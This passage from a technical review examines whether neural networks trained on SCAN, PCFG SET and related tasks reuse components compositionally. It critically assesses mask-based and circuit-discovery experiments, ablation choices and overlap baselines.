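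They then learned a separate mask on the training set of each of three splits ("turn left", add-jump and length), again using 25,000 steps per mask. Training the add-jump mask, for example, encouraged it to preserve the bare command "jump" and all the combinations of the other verbs, but not "jump twice". The researchers tested each masked network on the test set of the same split and, for comparison, tested a mask learned on the full problem.

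The word embeddings stayed fixed after the original training, so no mask could change how the network first represents "jump". With the LSTM's original embedding size, the network had many interchangeable ways to connect words to its hidden layer, so no single connection was likely to stay in the mask, and the final threshold removed the whole layer. Reducing the embeddings to 16 dimensions before training solved this problem.

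*Are Neural Nets Modular?* presents the SCAN accuracies as bar charts without printed values. The charts show that, in both architectures, the network does much worse on a split's test commands with a mask learned on that split's training set than with a mask learned on the full problem. The masked networks still do better than networks trained from the start on the split's training set, though the paper calls this advantage "marginal" in one sentence and significant in another.

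Csordás and colleagues also examined which of the LSTM decoder's weights the add-jump mask removed. The clearest difference was in the output layer, where each action has its own set of weights. The mask removed almost half of the weights for JUMP. They infer that the network had learned to detect many separate situations in which JUMP is the correct output, and that the output layer combines these detections.

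A similar pattern appeared in transformers trained on school mathematics, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations. After the transformers had been trained on problems of every difficulty, applying masks learned on easy problems lowered their accuracy on hard ones, although the same rules apply to both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard set contains some easy problems.

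### The case for combination-specific weights

An ordinary network that fails on add-jump might have a general rule for "twice" but fail to treat "jump" like the other verbs. Or it might have no general rule and write each action when it recognises certain patterns. Accuracy on the split can't distinguish between these explanations.

The mask experiment is meant to do so. The argument has four steps:

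1. The frozen network learned from many commands that combine "jump" with other words, and it can carry them out. It has therefore not missed the analogy.
2. The add-jump training set contains every rule that the test commands need. "Walk twice" and "run twice" require the rule for "twice", and the bare command "jump" requires the translation into JUMP.
3. If the network used the same weights for "twice" with every verb, the mask would have to keep them in order to preserve "walk twice".
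4. The masked network should then handle "jump twice" as well. Since accuracy on such commands falls sharply, they must depend on weights that "walk twice" does not need.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks learned weights for particular combinations and that the networks' solution is non-compositional. This claim concerns the weights that do the processing, whereas ROLE described only the encoder's output. In his thesis, Csordás concludes more cautiously that the experiment rules out the missed analogy as the only problem and makes a non-compositional solution likely.

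The length split is weaker evidence than add-jump. A network with general rules may still need extra weights to keep its hidden state accurate over 40 actions, and a mask learned on commands with at most 22 actions isn't trained to preserve those weights. The transformer was also unrepresentative. In the thesis, Csordás reports that later transformers with relative positional embeddings, which encode the distance between words, reached 100% on a version of the length split with a cutoff of 26 actions.

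The add-jump result is hard to interpret because even a compositional network should have some weights that only "jump" uses, as specialisation predicts for any primitive. Every solution has output weights for JUMP that affect no other action's score, so losing half of them doesn't by itself indicate that the network memorised combinations. The argument depends on finding weights specific to "jump twice". But the add-jump split withholds all combinations of "jump" at once, so it can't distinguish weights for a combination from weights that carry the word "jump" through longer commands.

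### A mask can find a cheaper solution

Step 3 of the argument also assumes that the mask keeps the weights that the full network uses for "walk twice". But the mask is trained to keep a small set of weights that is sufficient for the training commands. If some smaller set of weights also produces WALK WALK, the mask may keep that set and discard the general mechanism. The masked network would then fail on "jump twice" even though the full network uses one mechanism for both commands.

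The mask could cause this just by removing a safety margin, without any new mechanism. Suppose two decoder units both signal that JUMP is due, each adds to JUMP's score with a weight of 2, and the best competing action scores 1.5.

| Situation | Value of each unit | JUMP's score with both weights | JUMP's score with one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command "jump" | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Late in "jump around left twice" | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

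With both weights, the model outputs JUMP correctly for both "jump" and "jump around left twice". With only one, it still does so for "jump" but fails late in the longer command. The add-jump mask may drop the other weight because the only training command that contains "jump" doesn't need it. Accuracy on "jump around left twice" would then fall, and the mask would leave out half of these JUMP weights, even though both do the same job in both commands.

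The mask could also learn the wrong rule for "jump", because it is trained on the same data that lead ordinary networks to fail on add-jump. In those data, "jump" always means writing JUMP once and stopping. Mask training could therefore remove the analogy between "jump" and "walk" even if the frozen network contains it.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) shows that a mask can produce an accurate image classifier by selecting weights without changing them. If a network with random weights is large enough, it contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained network with the same number of parameters. The random network was not using that subnetwork to classify images before the search found it.

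Csordás and colleagues reply that a trained network differs because its subnetworks are already tuned to the task. They add that when a mask is learned on part of the original training data, the best choice is the subnetwork that already performs well. This is plausible when accuracy is the only goal, but the penalty also favours a smaller subnetwork that performs slightly worse.

They also tested directly whether masking changes the computation. They masked roughly half of a network's layers, either those near the input or those near the output, and left the rest intact. If the mask had created a different procedure, the masked layers should have produced outputs that the intact layers could not use. Accuracy fell only a little in every case, including the SCAN transformer, except for a large feedforward network for double addition with its early layers masked. The test did not include the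 SCAN LSTM, whose JUMP weights provide the most specific evidence.

This result makes it unlikely that masks usually create a wholly different procedure. It is weaker evidence against the problem in the example with two JUMP weights, where the mask keeps part of the original mechanism and that part is fully compatible with the rest of the network. A mask can leave the procedure intact but remove the redundancy that makes it work on harder commands.

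The double-addition networks do contain redundancy of this kind. In one variation, Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden-layer weights that a mask had selected for one pair, but left the input and output layers complete. The networks still scored around 90% on both pairs, so the selected weights were sufficient for that pair but not necessary. The researchers suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem.

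### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better experiment would be to learn a mask for the same frozen network on all commands except those containing "jump around right". The mask would still have to keep the weights needed for "jump" in long commands and for "around right" with the other verbs. A compositional network would need no further weights for "jump around right". Loula and colleagues' recurrent model solved almost all of a split like this, so the training data do not strongly bias a model towards handling "jump" incorrectly.

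If accuracy on "jump around right" still fell, the next step would be to find out whether the full network relies on the missing weights. Let $D$ be the weights that a mask learned on all commands keeps but the new mask drops. The researcher would restore the complete network, remove only $D$, and test commands with different verbs:

| "Jump around right" | "Walk around right" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
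| works | works | The full network has other weights that can do the job, and the mask had removed those too. |
| fails | works | "Jump around right" depends on weights that "walk around right" can do without. |
| fails | fails | The full network uses $D$ for both. The mask had found a cheaper way to do "walk around right". |

The middle row would support combination-specific weights, provided that other commands with "jump" still worked. The last row would confirm the objection. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers would show how much damage to expect from any removal. Learning the same masks on a network with random weights would show how well selecting weights, without training them, can solve SCAN.

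Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, did a similar removal on other tasks. In one, a network was given four images and had to find the one that broke a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". The researchers learned a mask that left the network able to judge "inside" while ignoring "touching". They then removed the selected weights from the full network and tested both judgements. They trained the original networks without dropout, which switches off random units during training, because dropout makes a network more robust to such removals.

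In many of their image and language models, removing the weights for one judgement left the other largely intact, though most models did not separate the two perfectly. This is evidence that some trained networks specialise, and it comes from removing weights from the full network, as the SCAN argument requires. It does not test reuse, because "inside" and "touching" are different functions. Testing reuse would mean learning the weights for "inside" on one set of shapes, removing them, and checking whether the network could still judge "inside" on another set.

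## Circuits for the string-edit functions of PCFG SET

Each PCFG SET function can stand alone, so a researcher can look for the part of a network that carries it out. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, did this for all ten functions in one trained transformer. They learned a mask over the model's activations for each function, whereas Csordás and colleagues had learned masks over weights for SCAN splits. The activations a mask keeps form a circuit. If the search succeeds, the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on its function even when constants replace all other activations.

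The model has six encoder layers, six decoder layers, a hidden size of 512 and about 58 million parameters. It was trained on about 83,000 examples covering all the functions and their combinations. It got 87.8% of the test set right, slightly less than the 92% of Hupkes and colleagues' transformer. Its accuracy was between 94% and 100% on the six unary functions, which take one string. Of the four binary functions, which take two strings, it did well on remove_first and remove_second but less well on append (85%) and prepend (83%).

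For each function, the researchers generated 20,000 inputs that contain no other function and used 16,000 of them to train the mask. Some inputs apply the function to its own output. For example, "remove_first remove_first A , B , B A" becomes B A.

### Learning a mask over activations

The mask covers the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules. There are two such modules in each encoder layer and three in each decoder layer, where a cross-attention module collects information from the encoder. With 512 outputs per module, the mask has 30 × 512 = 15,360 entries. Each entry applies at every position in the sequence. An entry $m_i$ turns the activation $z_i(x)$ into

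$$m_i\, z_i(x) + (1-m_i)\,\tilde z_i,$$

where the constant $\tilde z_i$ is the activation's average over the function's own inputs and over all positions. This is mean ablation. In a second set of experiments, Mondorf and colleagues set $\tilde z_i$ to 0 instead.

To find the mask by gradient descent, they adapted continuous sparsification, a method for pruning weights. Each entry is $\sigma(\beta s_i)$, where $s_i$ is a learned number and $\beta$ grows after every pass through the data, up to 200 for most functions. As $\beta$ grows, the entries move towards 0 or 1:

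| Learned number $s_i$ | Entry when β = 1 | β = 20 | β = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Early in training, every activation is partly present, and a small change in $s_i$ has a small effect on the output. By the end, the mask entries are nearly binary, and the researchers keep the activations for which $s_i$ is positive. Unlike the Gumbel-sigmoid masking used for SCAN, this method involves no random draws.

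Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(y^{\mathcal M}, y^{m}\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the full model's output distribution $y^{\mathcal M}$ and the masked model's distribution $y^m$. The second term penalises large circuits. Neither term uses the correct answers directly, so the mask is trained to reproduce the full model's outputs, including its mistakes.

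The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, has a large effect on what counts as the circuit. Mondorf and colleagues varied it for two functions and measured faithfulness, which is 1 when the circuit's output distribution is identical to the model's:

| λ | Copy: activations kept | Copy: faithfulness | Repeat: activations kept | Repeat: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.23 | 2% | 0.11 |
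| 0.001 | 11% | 0.83 | 14% | 0.73 |
| 0.0001 | 13% | 0.94 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 0.00001 | 16% | 0.99 | 32% | 0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 30% | 1.00 | 65% | 0.99 |

The size of the repeat circuit depends partly on how much unfaithfulness the researcher accepts, because there is no sharp cutoff for what belongs in it. It could reasonably contain a fifth of the activations or a third.

### A check on compiled transformers

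Mondorf and colleagues checked the method on networks whose circuits they knew. They wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and used the compiler Tracr to turn each program into transformer weights. The masks recovered all the neurons that the programs use, except those active only at the start-of-sequence marker, and the resulting circuits were perfectly faithful to the compiled models. The compiled echo program was only 42% accurate, and its circuit reproduced that behaviour.

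Finding circuits in the compiled networks is easier than finding them in the trained model. The compiled networks have between 15 and 74 hidden units, have no cross-attention, and process strings of four symbols. Each one carries out a single function, so the search doesn't have to separate functions, and there is probably no second mechanism for the same function. Testing the method on these networks makes a basic fault in it unlikely, but can't show that it finds the right components when ten functions share a network. The main experiments use the trained transformer, although *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) describes the study as limited to compiled models.

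### How large and how faithful the circuits are

Faithfulness is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two output distributions with their average $\bar y$:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{2\log 2}\Big(D_{KL}(y^m\,\|\,\bar y) + D_{KL}(y^{\mathcal M}\,\|\,\bar y)\Big).$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Intermediate values of $F$ can make a circuit seem closer to the full model than it is. For example, if the full model is certain that the next symbol is A and the circuit gives A and B equal chances, $F$ is still 0.69. The researchers therefore also report how often the circuit produces the whole output correctly.

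| Function | Activations kept | Faithfulness | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 13% | 0.94 | 99% | 100% |
| echo | 15% | 0.96 | 93% | 100% |
| reverse | 16% | 0.96 | 96% | 99% |
| swap | 16% | 0.95 | 94% | 100% |
| shift | 16% | 0.95 | 95% | 99% |
| repeat | 20% | 0.95 | 86% | 94% |
| remove_second | 16% | 0.92 | 92% | 100% |
| remove_first | 28% | 0.99 | 97% | 98% |
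| append | 34% | 0.90 | 75% | 85% |
| prepend | 39% | 0.93 | 73% | 83% |

These circuits do well on the test of sufficiency. The model still reverses 96% of strings correctly when 84% of its activations are fixed at constants.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex functions use more of the network, since append, prepend and remove_first have the largest circuits. But they trained all the binary masks with a penalty ten times weaker than for the unary masks. With the weaker penalty, the circuit for the unary function repeat grows to 32% of the activations, larger than the circuit for remove_first and nearly as large as the one for append. Complexity is therefore a less certain explanation for the gap between unary and binary functions, though it may still explain differences among the binary functions, since remove_second needs only 16% of the activations.

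According to the published figures for each module, slightly more than half of the copy circuit is in the encoder, and about 35% is in the decoder's cross-attention. Cross-attention makes up most of the decoder's share, as one would expect of a function that only moves symbols from input to output. The circuit keeps between 17% and 42% of the activations in each cross-attention module, but at most 3% in the other decoder modules from the third layer onwards.

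The circuit sizes also suggest that the encoder might work out the new order of a string, leaving the decoder to retrieve symbols in much the same way for every function. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift keep 23% to 25% of the encoder's activations, compared with 18% for copy, while all four circuits keep 10% to 12% of the decoder's activations. Similar sizes don't show that the decoder parts are the same, though. One could test the idea by joining the encoder part of the reverse circuit to the decoder part of the copy circuit and checking whether the result still reverses strings. Mondorf and colleagues report no such experiment.

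### Testing a circuit on another function

If one function uses another as a part, the circuit for the first should be able to perform both. Mondorf and colleagues therefore ran each circuit on inputs for the other functions, keeping the constants from the circuit's own function.

Average faithfulness is misleading here because different functions often produce the same symbols. The correct output for "swap A B C D" is D B C A, which has B and C in the same places as a copy. The copy circuit's faithfulness on swap inputs is 0.64 across all output positions but 0.01 at the positions where the two functions require different symbols, so the circuit evidently copies these inputs instead of swapping them.

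This result is weak evidence that copying is separate from swapping, because the experiment would probably give it even if the two were not separate. The mask was trained only on copy inputs, so it had no incentive to preserve the model's response to the word "swap". The 87% of activations outside the circuit are also fixed at their averages over copy inputs. If some of these normally determine which function later layers apply, they now select copying for every input. Showing that the full model has a separate copy mechanism would require removing the copy circuit from it and finding that it can still swap.

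The copy circuit also produces fully correct outputs for 16% of swap inputs and 10% of reverse inputs. This may be because some inputs apply the same function twice. For example, "swap swap A B C" returns the original string, so copying the string gives the correct output.

The echo, repeat and swap circuits get 83%, 90% and 65% of copy inputs right. Given "copy A B C", the repeat circuit scores 1.00 at the position after C, where copy has to stop and repeat would start the string again. The circuit therefore still responds to the instruction, even though its constants come from repeat inputs. The reverse circuit gets no copy inputs right, and the copy circuit gets no echo or repeat inputs right.

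Among the binary functions, the prepend circuit gets 64% of append inputs, 41% of remove_first inputs and 88% of remove_second inputs right. As the largest circuit, it may contain general mechanisms for handling two strings. The remove_first circuit gets 55% of remove_second inputs right, but the remove_second circuit gets no remove_first inputs right. Mondorf and colleagues point out that remove_second may need little more than copying up to the comma and stopping.

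### How much overlap to expect by chance

The circuits also share activations. Of the 45 pairs, 32 have an intersection over union (IoU) between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap more, at 0.36 to 0.42, and those for append and prepend reach 0.46.

Two circuits chosen at random would share some activations too. Suppose that one keeps a fraction $p$ of the activations and the other independently keeps a fraction $q$. They share a fraction $pq$ on average, and their union covers $p+q-pq$, so in a large network

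$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

The circuits for reverse and swap, at 16% each, would have an overlap of about 0.09 by chance (0.0256 / 0.2944), compared with the reported 0.42. The chance value is higher for larger circuits, reaching 0.22 for append and prepend.

The formula assumes that every activation is equally likely to be in a circuit. In this model that is clearly wrong, because almost all the unary circuits keep many activations in the last cross-attention module and almost none in the last decoder self-attention and feed-forward modules. A stricter baseline draws each circuit's activations at random within each module, using the published share for that module:

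| Pair | Chance, whole network | Chance, within modules | Reported IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse and swap | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| copy and echo | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| repeat and reverse | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| append and prepend | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| copy and prepend | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

All five pairs overlap more than either baseline predicts. The difference is large for related functions but too small to mean much for copy and prepend. The published overlaps are not quite consistent with the published circuit sizes, perhaps because of averaging over modules, so a gap of 0.04 is too small to rely on.

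Overlap also depends on how finely the circuits are divided. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares task circuits in language models. With one method, any two circuits in the Gemma-2 models share most of their whole components, with overlaps from 0.62 to 1.00. Circuits made of single neurons overlap by at most 0.19, except for one pair of closely related tasks. The PCFG SET circuits consist of single activations, so their overlaps are high by comparison. However, the network has to produce strings from the same alphabet for every function, so its circuits would probably share components whether or not it reuses a function such as copy.

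The overlap between two circuits' activations is a poor predictor of which functions both can perform. Reverse, swap and shift have some of the most similar circuits, but the reverse circuit gets only 1% of swap inputs and no shift inputs right. The other circuits contain only 42% to 57% of the copy circuit, although Mondorf and colleagues describe it as "largely embedded within the other circuits". The repeat circuit contains the smallest share, 42%, but copies 90% of strings correctly, while the reverse circuit contains 57% and can't copy at all. The repeat circuit must therefore copy largely through activations outside the copy circuit, so the copy circuit can't be the only set of activations in this model that can copy.

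### Averages or zeros

The choice of constants changes the circuits considerably. When Mondorf and colleagues learned new masks with zero ablation, the circuits were somewhat smaller, ranging from 8% of the activations for copy to 37% for prepend. Their order by size stayed nearly the same, but the selected activations changed. The zero-ablated and mean-ablated circuits for copy have an IoU of only 0.19. The mean-ablated copy circuit overlaps more with the mean-ablated circuits of every other function except append and prepend than it does with the zero-ablated copy circuit.

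The two prepend circuits are more alike, with an IoU of 0.54. Mondorf and colleagues also trained five prepend masks with different random seeds and obtained identical circuits. The search is therefore repeatable, as expected when the model is frozen and the method makes no random draws. But the same model yields a substantially different circuit when zeros replace the averages, so the circuit is not unique.

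Zero ablation also lowers performance. The unary circuits' accuracy on their own functions falls to between 23% (repeat) and 86% (shift), with swap dropping from 94% to 25%. The binary circuits barely change. The zeros themselves may cause part of the unary circuits' drop. Replacing activations with their averages over swap inputs also preserves the information that the function is swap, which the circuit has to carry itself under zero ablation.

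The ability of other circuits to copy depends on this choice as well:

| Circuit | Accuracy on copy inputs, mean ablation | Accuracy on copy inputs, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| echo | 83% | 1% |
| repeat | 90% | 1% |
| swap | 65% | 1% |
| copy | 99% | 71% |

The zero-ablated swap and repeat circuits perform their own functions poorly, so one wouldn't expect them to copy well. The echo circuit is a better comparison, because it still gets 76% of echo inputs right but almost no copy inputs. The claim that echo contains a working copy operation therefore holds only when the missing activations are replaced with averages rather than zeros. The prepend circuit, however, still works on the other binary functions under zero ablation, with accuracies of 61% on append, 51% on remove_first and 99% on remove_second.

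### Combining two circuits

Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by taking their union, which keeps every activation that either circuit keeps and sets the rest to their average values for the first circuit's function. The gain in the table is the union's improvement over the better of the two separate circuits.

| Union (first + second) | First function: alone → union | Second function: alone → union | Largest gain on another function |
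|---|---|---|---|
| repeat + reverse | 86% → 69% | 96% → 10% | echo: 6% → 78% |
| swap + reverse | 94% → 60% | 96% → 45% | shift: 7% → 33% |
| swap + repeat | 94% → 84% | 86% → 0% | reverse: 27% → 56% |
| shift + echo | 95% → 56% | 93% → 46% | copy: 83% → 94% |
| reverse + echo | 96% → 80% | 93% → 6% | swap: 8% → 27% |

In the first row, neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can echo, but their union gets 78% of echo inputs right. The researchers take the unions as a sign of some modularity, because two circuits can combine into a network with abilities that neither had alone.

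However, echo is not a combination of repeating and reversing. "Echo A B C" gives A B C C, whereas reversing a repeated string gives C B A C B A. The full model could already echo, so the union recovered an ability that masking had removed. It had a good chance of doing so because the repeat circuit contains about half of the echo circuit and the reverse circuit contains 46%. Their union therefore contains between about half and nearly all of the echo circuit.

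The repeat circuit was also closer to echoing than its 6% accuracy suggests, because an output counts as correct only if every symbol is right. Its faithfulness on echo inputs was already 0.83, and its zero-ablated counterpart, which contains nothing from a reverse circuit by design, gets 55% of them right. The union may only have corrected how the repeat circuit ends its output.

If the two circuits were separable modules, their union should perform both functions, but the union of the repeat and reverse circuits reverses only 10% of strings. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem when they combined circuits that recognise individual speech sounds in HuBERT, a speech model. For every pair of vowels, a simple union did substantially worse than running the two circuits separately. They say this happens because the denser circuit dominates the union and because components that help one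 circuit can interfere with the other.

Circuit density doesn't explain which function keeps more of its accuracy in the PCFG SET unions. The reverse and echo circuits are nearly the same size, but reverse keeps 80% accuracy and echo falls to 6%. Repeat has a larger circuit than swap and still falls to 0% in their union. In all five unions, the first function keeps more of its accuracy, and it also supplies the averages used as constants. This suggests that the averages help determine which function the model carries out. Exchanging the two sets of constants would test this, but the paper reports each union in only one order. It also reports no unions of zero-ablated circuits, for which order makes no difference.

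The paper also does not compare the unions with random additions of equal size. Adding the reverse circuit to the repeat circuit restores roughly 1,300 activations. Any large addition might help, since restoring all the missing activations would give back the full model, which echoes almost perfectly. A fair control would add the same number of randomly chosen activations from the same modules and repeat this with many random selections. If random additions left echo near 6%, the union's 78% would depend on something specific to the reverse circuit. If they often raised echo to a similar level, the union would show only that the repeat circuit was missing some useful activations.

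*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) applies this type of control to removals instead of additions. It compares removing selected attention heads from language models with removing random heads, using ten random samples for each combination of task and model. The effects of random removals in the first layers varied widely, so a single random sample would not be enough.

It would also be useful to compare the union with a mask learned on repeat and reverse inputs together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when a circuit is learned from a mixture of two language tasks, 88% to 99% of its connections also appear in at least one of the separate circuits. If the same were true here, a mask for both functions would keep mostly activations already in the union, which would suggest that the union fails to reverse strings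 because of its constants or interference between the circuits.

### Functions inside other functions

All these results come from one trained model and may not hold for another. Training more models would have taken little compute, since the base models took about 12 GPU hours, but finding the circuits took about 4,700 hours, including failed runs and the search for good settings.

Mondorf and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits may be incomplete, omitting components the full model uses for the function. They didn't remove a circuit from the full model to see whether its function failed or other functions survived, so the experiments test whether a circuit is sufficient for its function, but not whether it is necessary or selective.

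The data leave out inputs that combine different functions, which matter most for composition. The data for the reverse mask include "reverse A B C" and "reverse reverse A B C", but not "reverse echo A B C", where echo produces A B C C and reverse turns it into C C B A. The full model may handle "reverse" differently when its argument is the output of another function, and a mask trained on reverse alone can't show whether it does. The accuracy figures also don't separate single from self-nested inputs.

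A first test could use the existing masks to run the union of the reverse and echo circuits on inputs that nest the two functions in both orders, with each set of constants in turn. The full model's accuracy on the same inputs would be the upper limit, and unions with random activations would be the baseline. High accuracy would be much better evidence of reusable parts than a union that happens to recover a third function. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret. The model might need extra components to pass the result of one function to the other, or the union might damage the functions before they are combined, since it echoes only 6% of strings correctly even when echo is applied alone.

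## Whether composed tasks reuse the same components, and whether the answer is unique

The PCFG SET circuits don't establish whether a function uses the same components inside a larger expression, or whether the search could have returned a different set that works equally well. The newest evidence on both questions comes from transformers trained on other controlled tasks. These tasks also have known parts, but their results apply to SCAN and PCFG SET only by analogy.

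### One adder for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer to add two numbers, looking up the value of any that are given as variables. For example, one input sets c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, and the model has to compute b + 19, which is 36. Other inputs add two plain numbers or two variables. There are 12 variables, and all sums are modulo 59. A model that reuses one addition mechanism should compute 17 + 19 in the same way whether 17 appears in the sum itself or comes from b.

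The training data left out about 30% of the 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers, whether written as numerals or variables. For example, if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. Some variables also never appeared in one of the two positions of a sum. The model was over 98% accurate on every kind of sum, including 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions.

The model has two attention layers with one head each, and a single feed-forward module after the second. For b + 19, it works as follows:

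1. In the first attention layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, so 17 now carries the label b. The position that will produce the answer picks up the two operands, b and 19.
2. In the second attention layer, the answer position attends to 19 and to the number labelled b.
3. The same layer adds the vectors for 17 and 19, and the feed-forward module converts the result into 36.

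If this description is right, the last step should work without the rest of the network. Exoo and colleagues therefore computed

$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}\big(V e_n + V e_m\big)$$

for every pair of numbers $n$ and $m$. Here $e_n$ is the embedding of $n$, $V$ is the linear map that the second attention layer applies to whatever it attends to, MLP is the feed-forward module, and $W_U$ is the output layer. The result was correct for 99.94% of pairs, or all but two.

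The evidence for reuse comes from the vectors that enter the feed-forward module. When two inputs require the same sum, one with plain numbers and the other with variables, their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Vectors for different sums are much less similar. Since the module is a fixed function, nearly identical vectors must produce nearly the same activity in its hidden units. This is stronger evidence than an overlap between two masks, which shows that the tasks share components but not that those components compute the same thing.

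The design made reuse likely, though, because the model had only one feed-forward module and no other layer where a second adder could form. A deeper network might add plain numbers in one layer and variables in another. The analysis of the mechanism also covers only one training run.

Csordás and colleagues' double-addition networks, by contrast, did not use one adder for both pairs of numbers. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs, whereas in *Assign and Add* attention moves every pair to the same position in the same format. This difference fits Csordás and colleagues' suggestion that reuse is rare because routing is hard to learn.

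The model learned in three phases. During roughly the first 5,000 training steps, it learned to add plain numbers. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply as the attention layers began to retrieve assigned values. Finally, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, the model extended this retrieval to a variable in a position left out of the training data. The adder therefore existed before the model could use variables, and the later phases connected new inputs to it.

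Exoo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this order. They prove that, in a simplified model whose adder already works, the first gradient step on sums with one variable mainly strengthens the match between a variable in the sum and the same variable in its assignment. In their experiments, the model generalised to all sums with two variables only when these were at least about a fifth as common in training as sums of plain numbers.

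### Heads that apply any function

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied a transformer with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and eight attention heads per layer. It is the same general type as the PCFG SET model but much smaller. Each prompt defines its own words, so a symbol such as S can mean "swap" in one prompt and something else in the next. The model answered 98% of 2,000 new prompts correctly.

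Suppose that a prompt defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and gives the example "A S D = pink red". The question "B S A" then has the answer "red blue", because S puts the colour of its second argument first. Tang and colleagues traced the answer through a chain of attention heads:

| Head | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Question broadcast | A and B in the definitions receive their positions in the question: B is first and A is third. |
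| Primitive pairing | The colours receive these positions from their symbols: blue is first and red is third. |
| Primitive and function retrieval (two heads) | In the example, pink receives the position of D in "A S D", which is third. |
| Scanner | At its first step, the decoder attends to pink and receives "third". |
| Output | The decoder attends to the colour that is third in the question, red, and writes it. |

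At the next step, the scanner moves to "red" in the example. This colour comes from A, which is in first position, so the decoder writes "blue", the colour of the first symbol in the question.

This network reuses a general procedure for carrying out whatever function the prompt defines. It needs no separate part for "swap", because the prompt supplies the function's meaning. In SCAN, "twice" always means the same thing, so a model could have either components dedicated to "twice" or a general procedure that takes the modifier as input. A search for dedicated components would miss the general procedure.

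Tang and colleagues identified the heads with mean ablation, testing sufficiency by keeping only one head and necessity by removing only one. The question-broadcast and primitive-pairing heads showed up in the sufficiency test, but the two retrieval heads showed up clearly only in the necessity test. Each retrieval head supplies part of the information, since the network has to compare the positions of D and S to work out where D stands in the example.

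The researchers also swapped the position information of A and B inside the question-broadcast head. The output head then shifted its attention from red to blue, as their account predicts. They did not show a complete change in the model's output, because other heads do similar work. The questions apply one function to simple arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same heads would handle a function nested inside another.

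### Components that appear only in composed tasks

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) focuses on nesting in transformers that write single proof steps in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The four atomic tasks each use at most one logical rule, and the five composed tasks combine rules. For instance, to prove "p and q", the model writes "And.intro h_p h_q", where h_p and h_q are the given proofs of p and q. To prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, it writes "Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)". Both answers contain "And.intro h_p h_q", so the model could use the same components to produce it.

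Sheng and Fu learned a mask for each task over attention outputs and feed-forward neurons. They call a component a bridge node if it belongs to the circuit for a composed task, $C_t$, but not to any of the circuits $C_t^{(i)}$ for the matching atomic tasks. The bridge fraction is

$$\frac{\left|C_t \setminus \bigcup_i C_t^{(i)}\right|}{|C_t|}.$$

If composition needed nothing beyond the atomic circuits, the bridge fraction would be close to zero. It averaged 34% and 16% in the two groups of models trained first on atomic tasks, then on a mixture, and finally with reinforcement learning on composed tasks. It was at most 5.4% in all the other groups. The same two groups also gained the most accuracy on composed tasks from reinforcement learning, 25 and 31 percentage points. Sheng and Fu treat this only as a sign that the bridge fraction and the accuracy gains are connected, since it depends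 on two groups.

They then removed all the bridge nodes from a model in which 75% of the weights are zero. Accuracy on the composed tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the matching atomic tasks stayed at 99.5–100%.

The atomic result is less informative than it looks, because bridge nodes lie outside the atomic circuits by definition. Removing them leaves components that are already sufficient for the atomic tasks. The loss on composed tasks is more informative, but it could partly reflect the number of components removed. When Sheng and Fu compared smaller groups of bridge nodes with other nodes of the same type and layer, which group was more specific to composition depended on the task.

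A different experiment makes the bridge nodes look less important. The researchers kept only the atomic circuits that match a composed task and ablated everything else. In the sparse models, this preserved 92% of the correct predictions, averaged over five composed tasks and three training seeds. This is puzzling because removing the bridge nodes from a complete model can reduce accuracy to 29.5%. One difficult task or an unusual seed may explain the discrepancy, since the removal experiment used only one seed. The remaining components might also interfere once the bridge nodes are gone.

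Only part of the 92% is evidence of reuse. Circuits for the wrong atomic tasks preserved 72%, while random components from the same layers preserved 33%. Much of what the atomic circuits contribute is therefore probably general processing for reading the problem and writing an answer in Lean. The 20-point difference between the right and wrong atomic circuits is better evidence that composed tasks reuse specific rules.

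It is also unclear whether the bridge nodes combine rules in general or store particular combinations. One group of models scored 96% on familiar kinds of problem but 0.4% on more deeply nested ones, so their method of composing had not become general. Removing the bridge nodes for "(p and q) or r" and then testing "(p or q) and r" would help to distinguish the two, because general machinery for nesting should matter for both formulas.

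### Overlap produced by a tie

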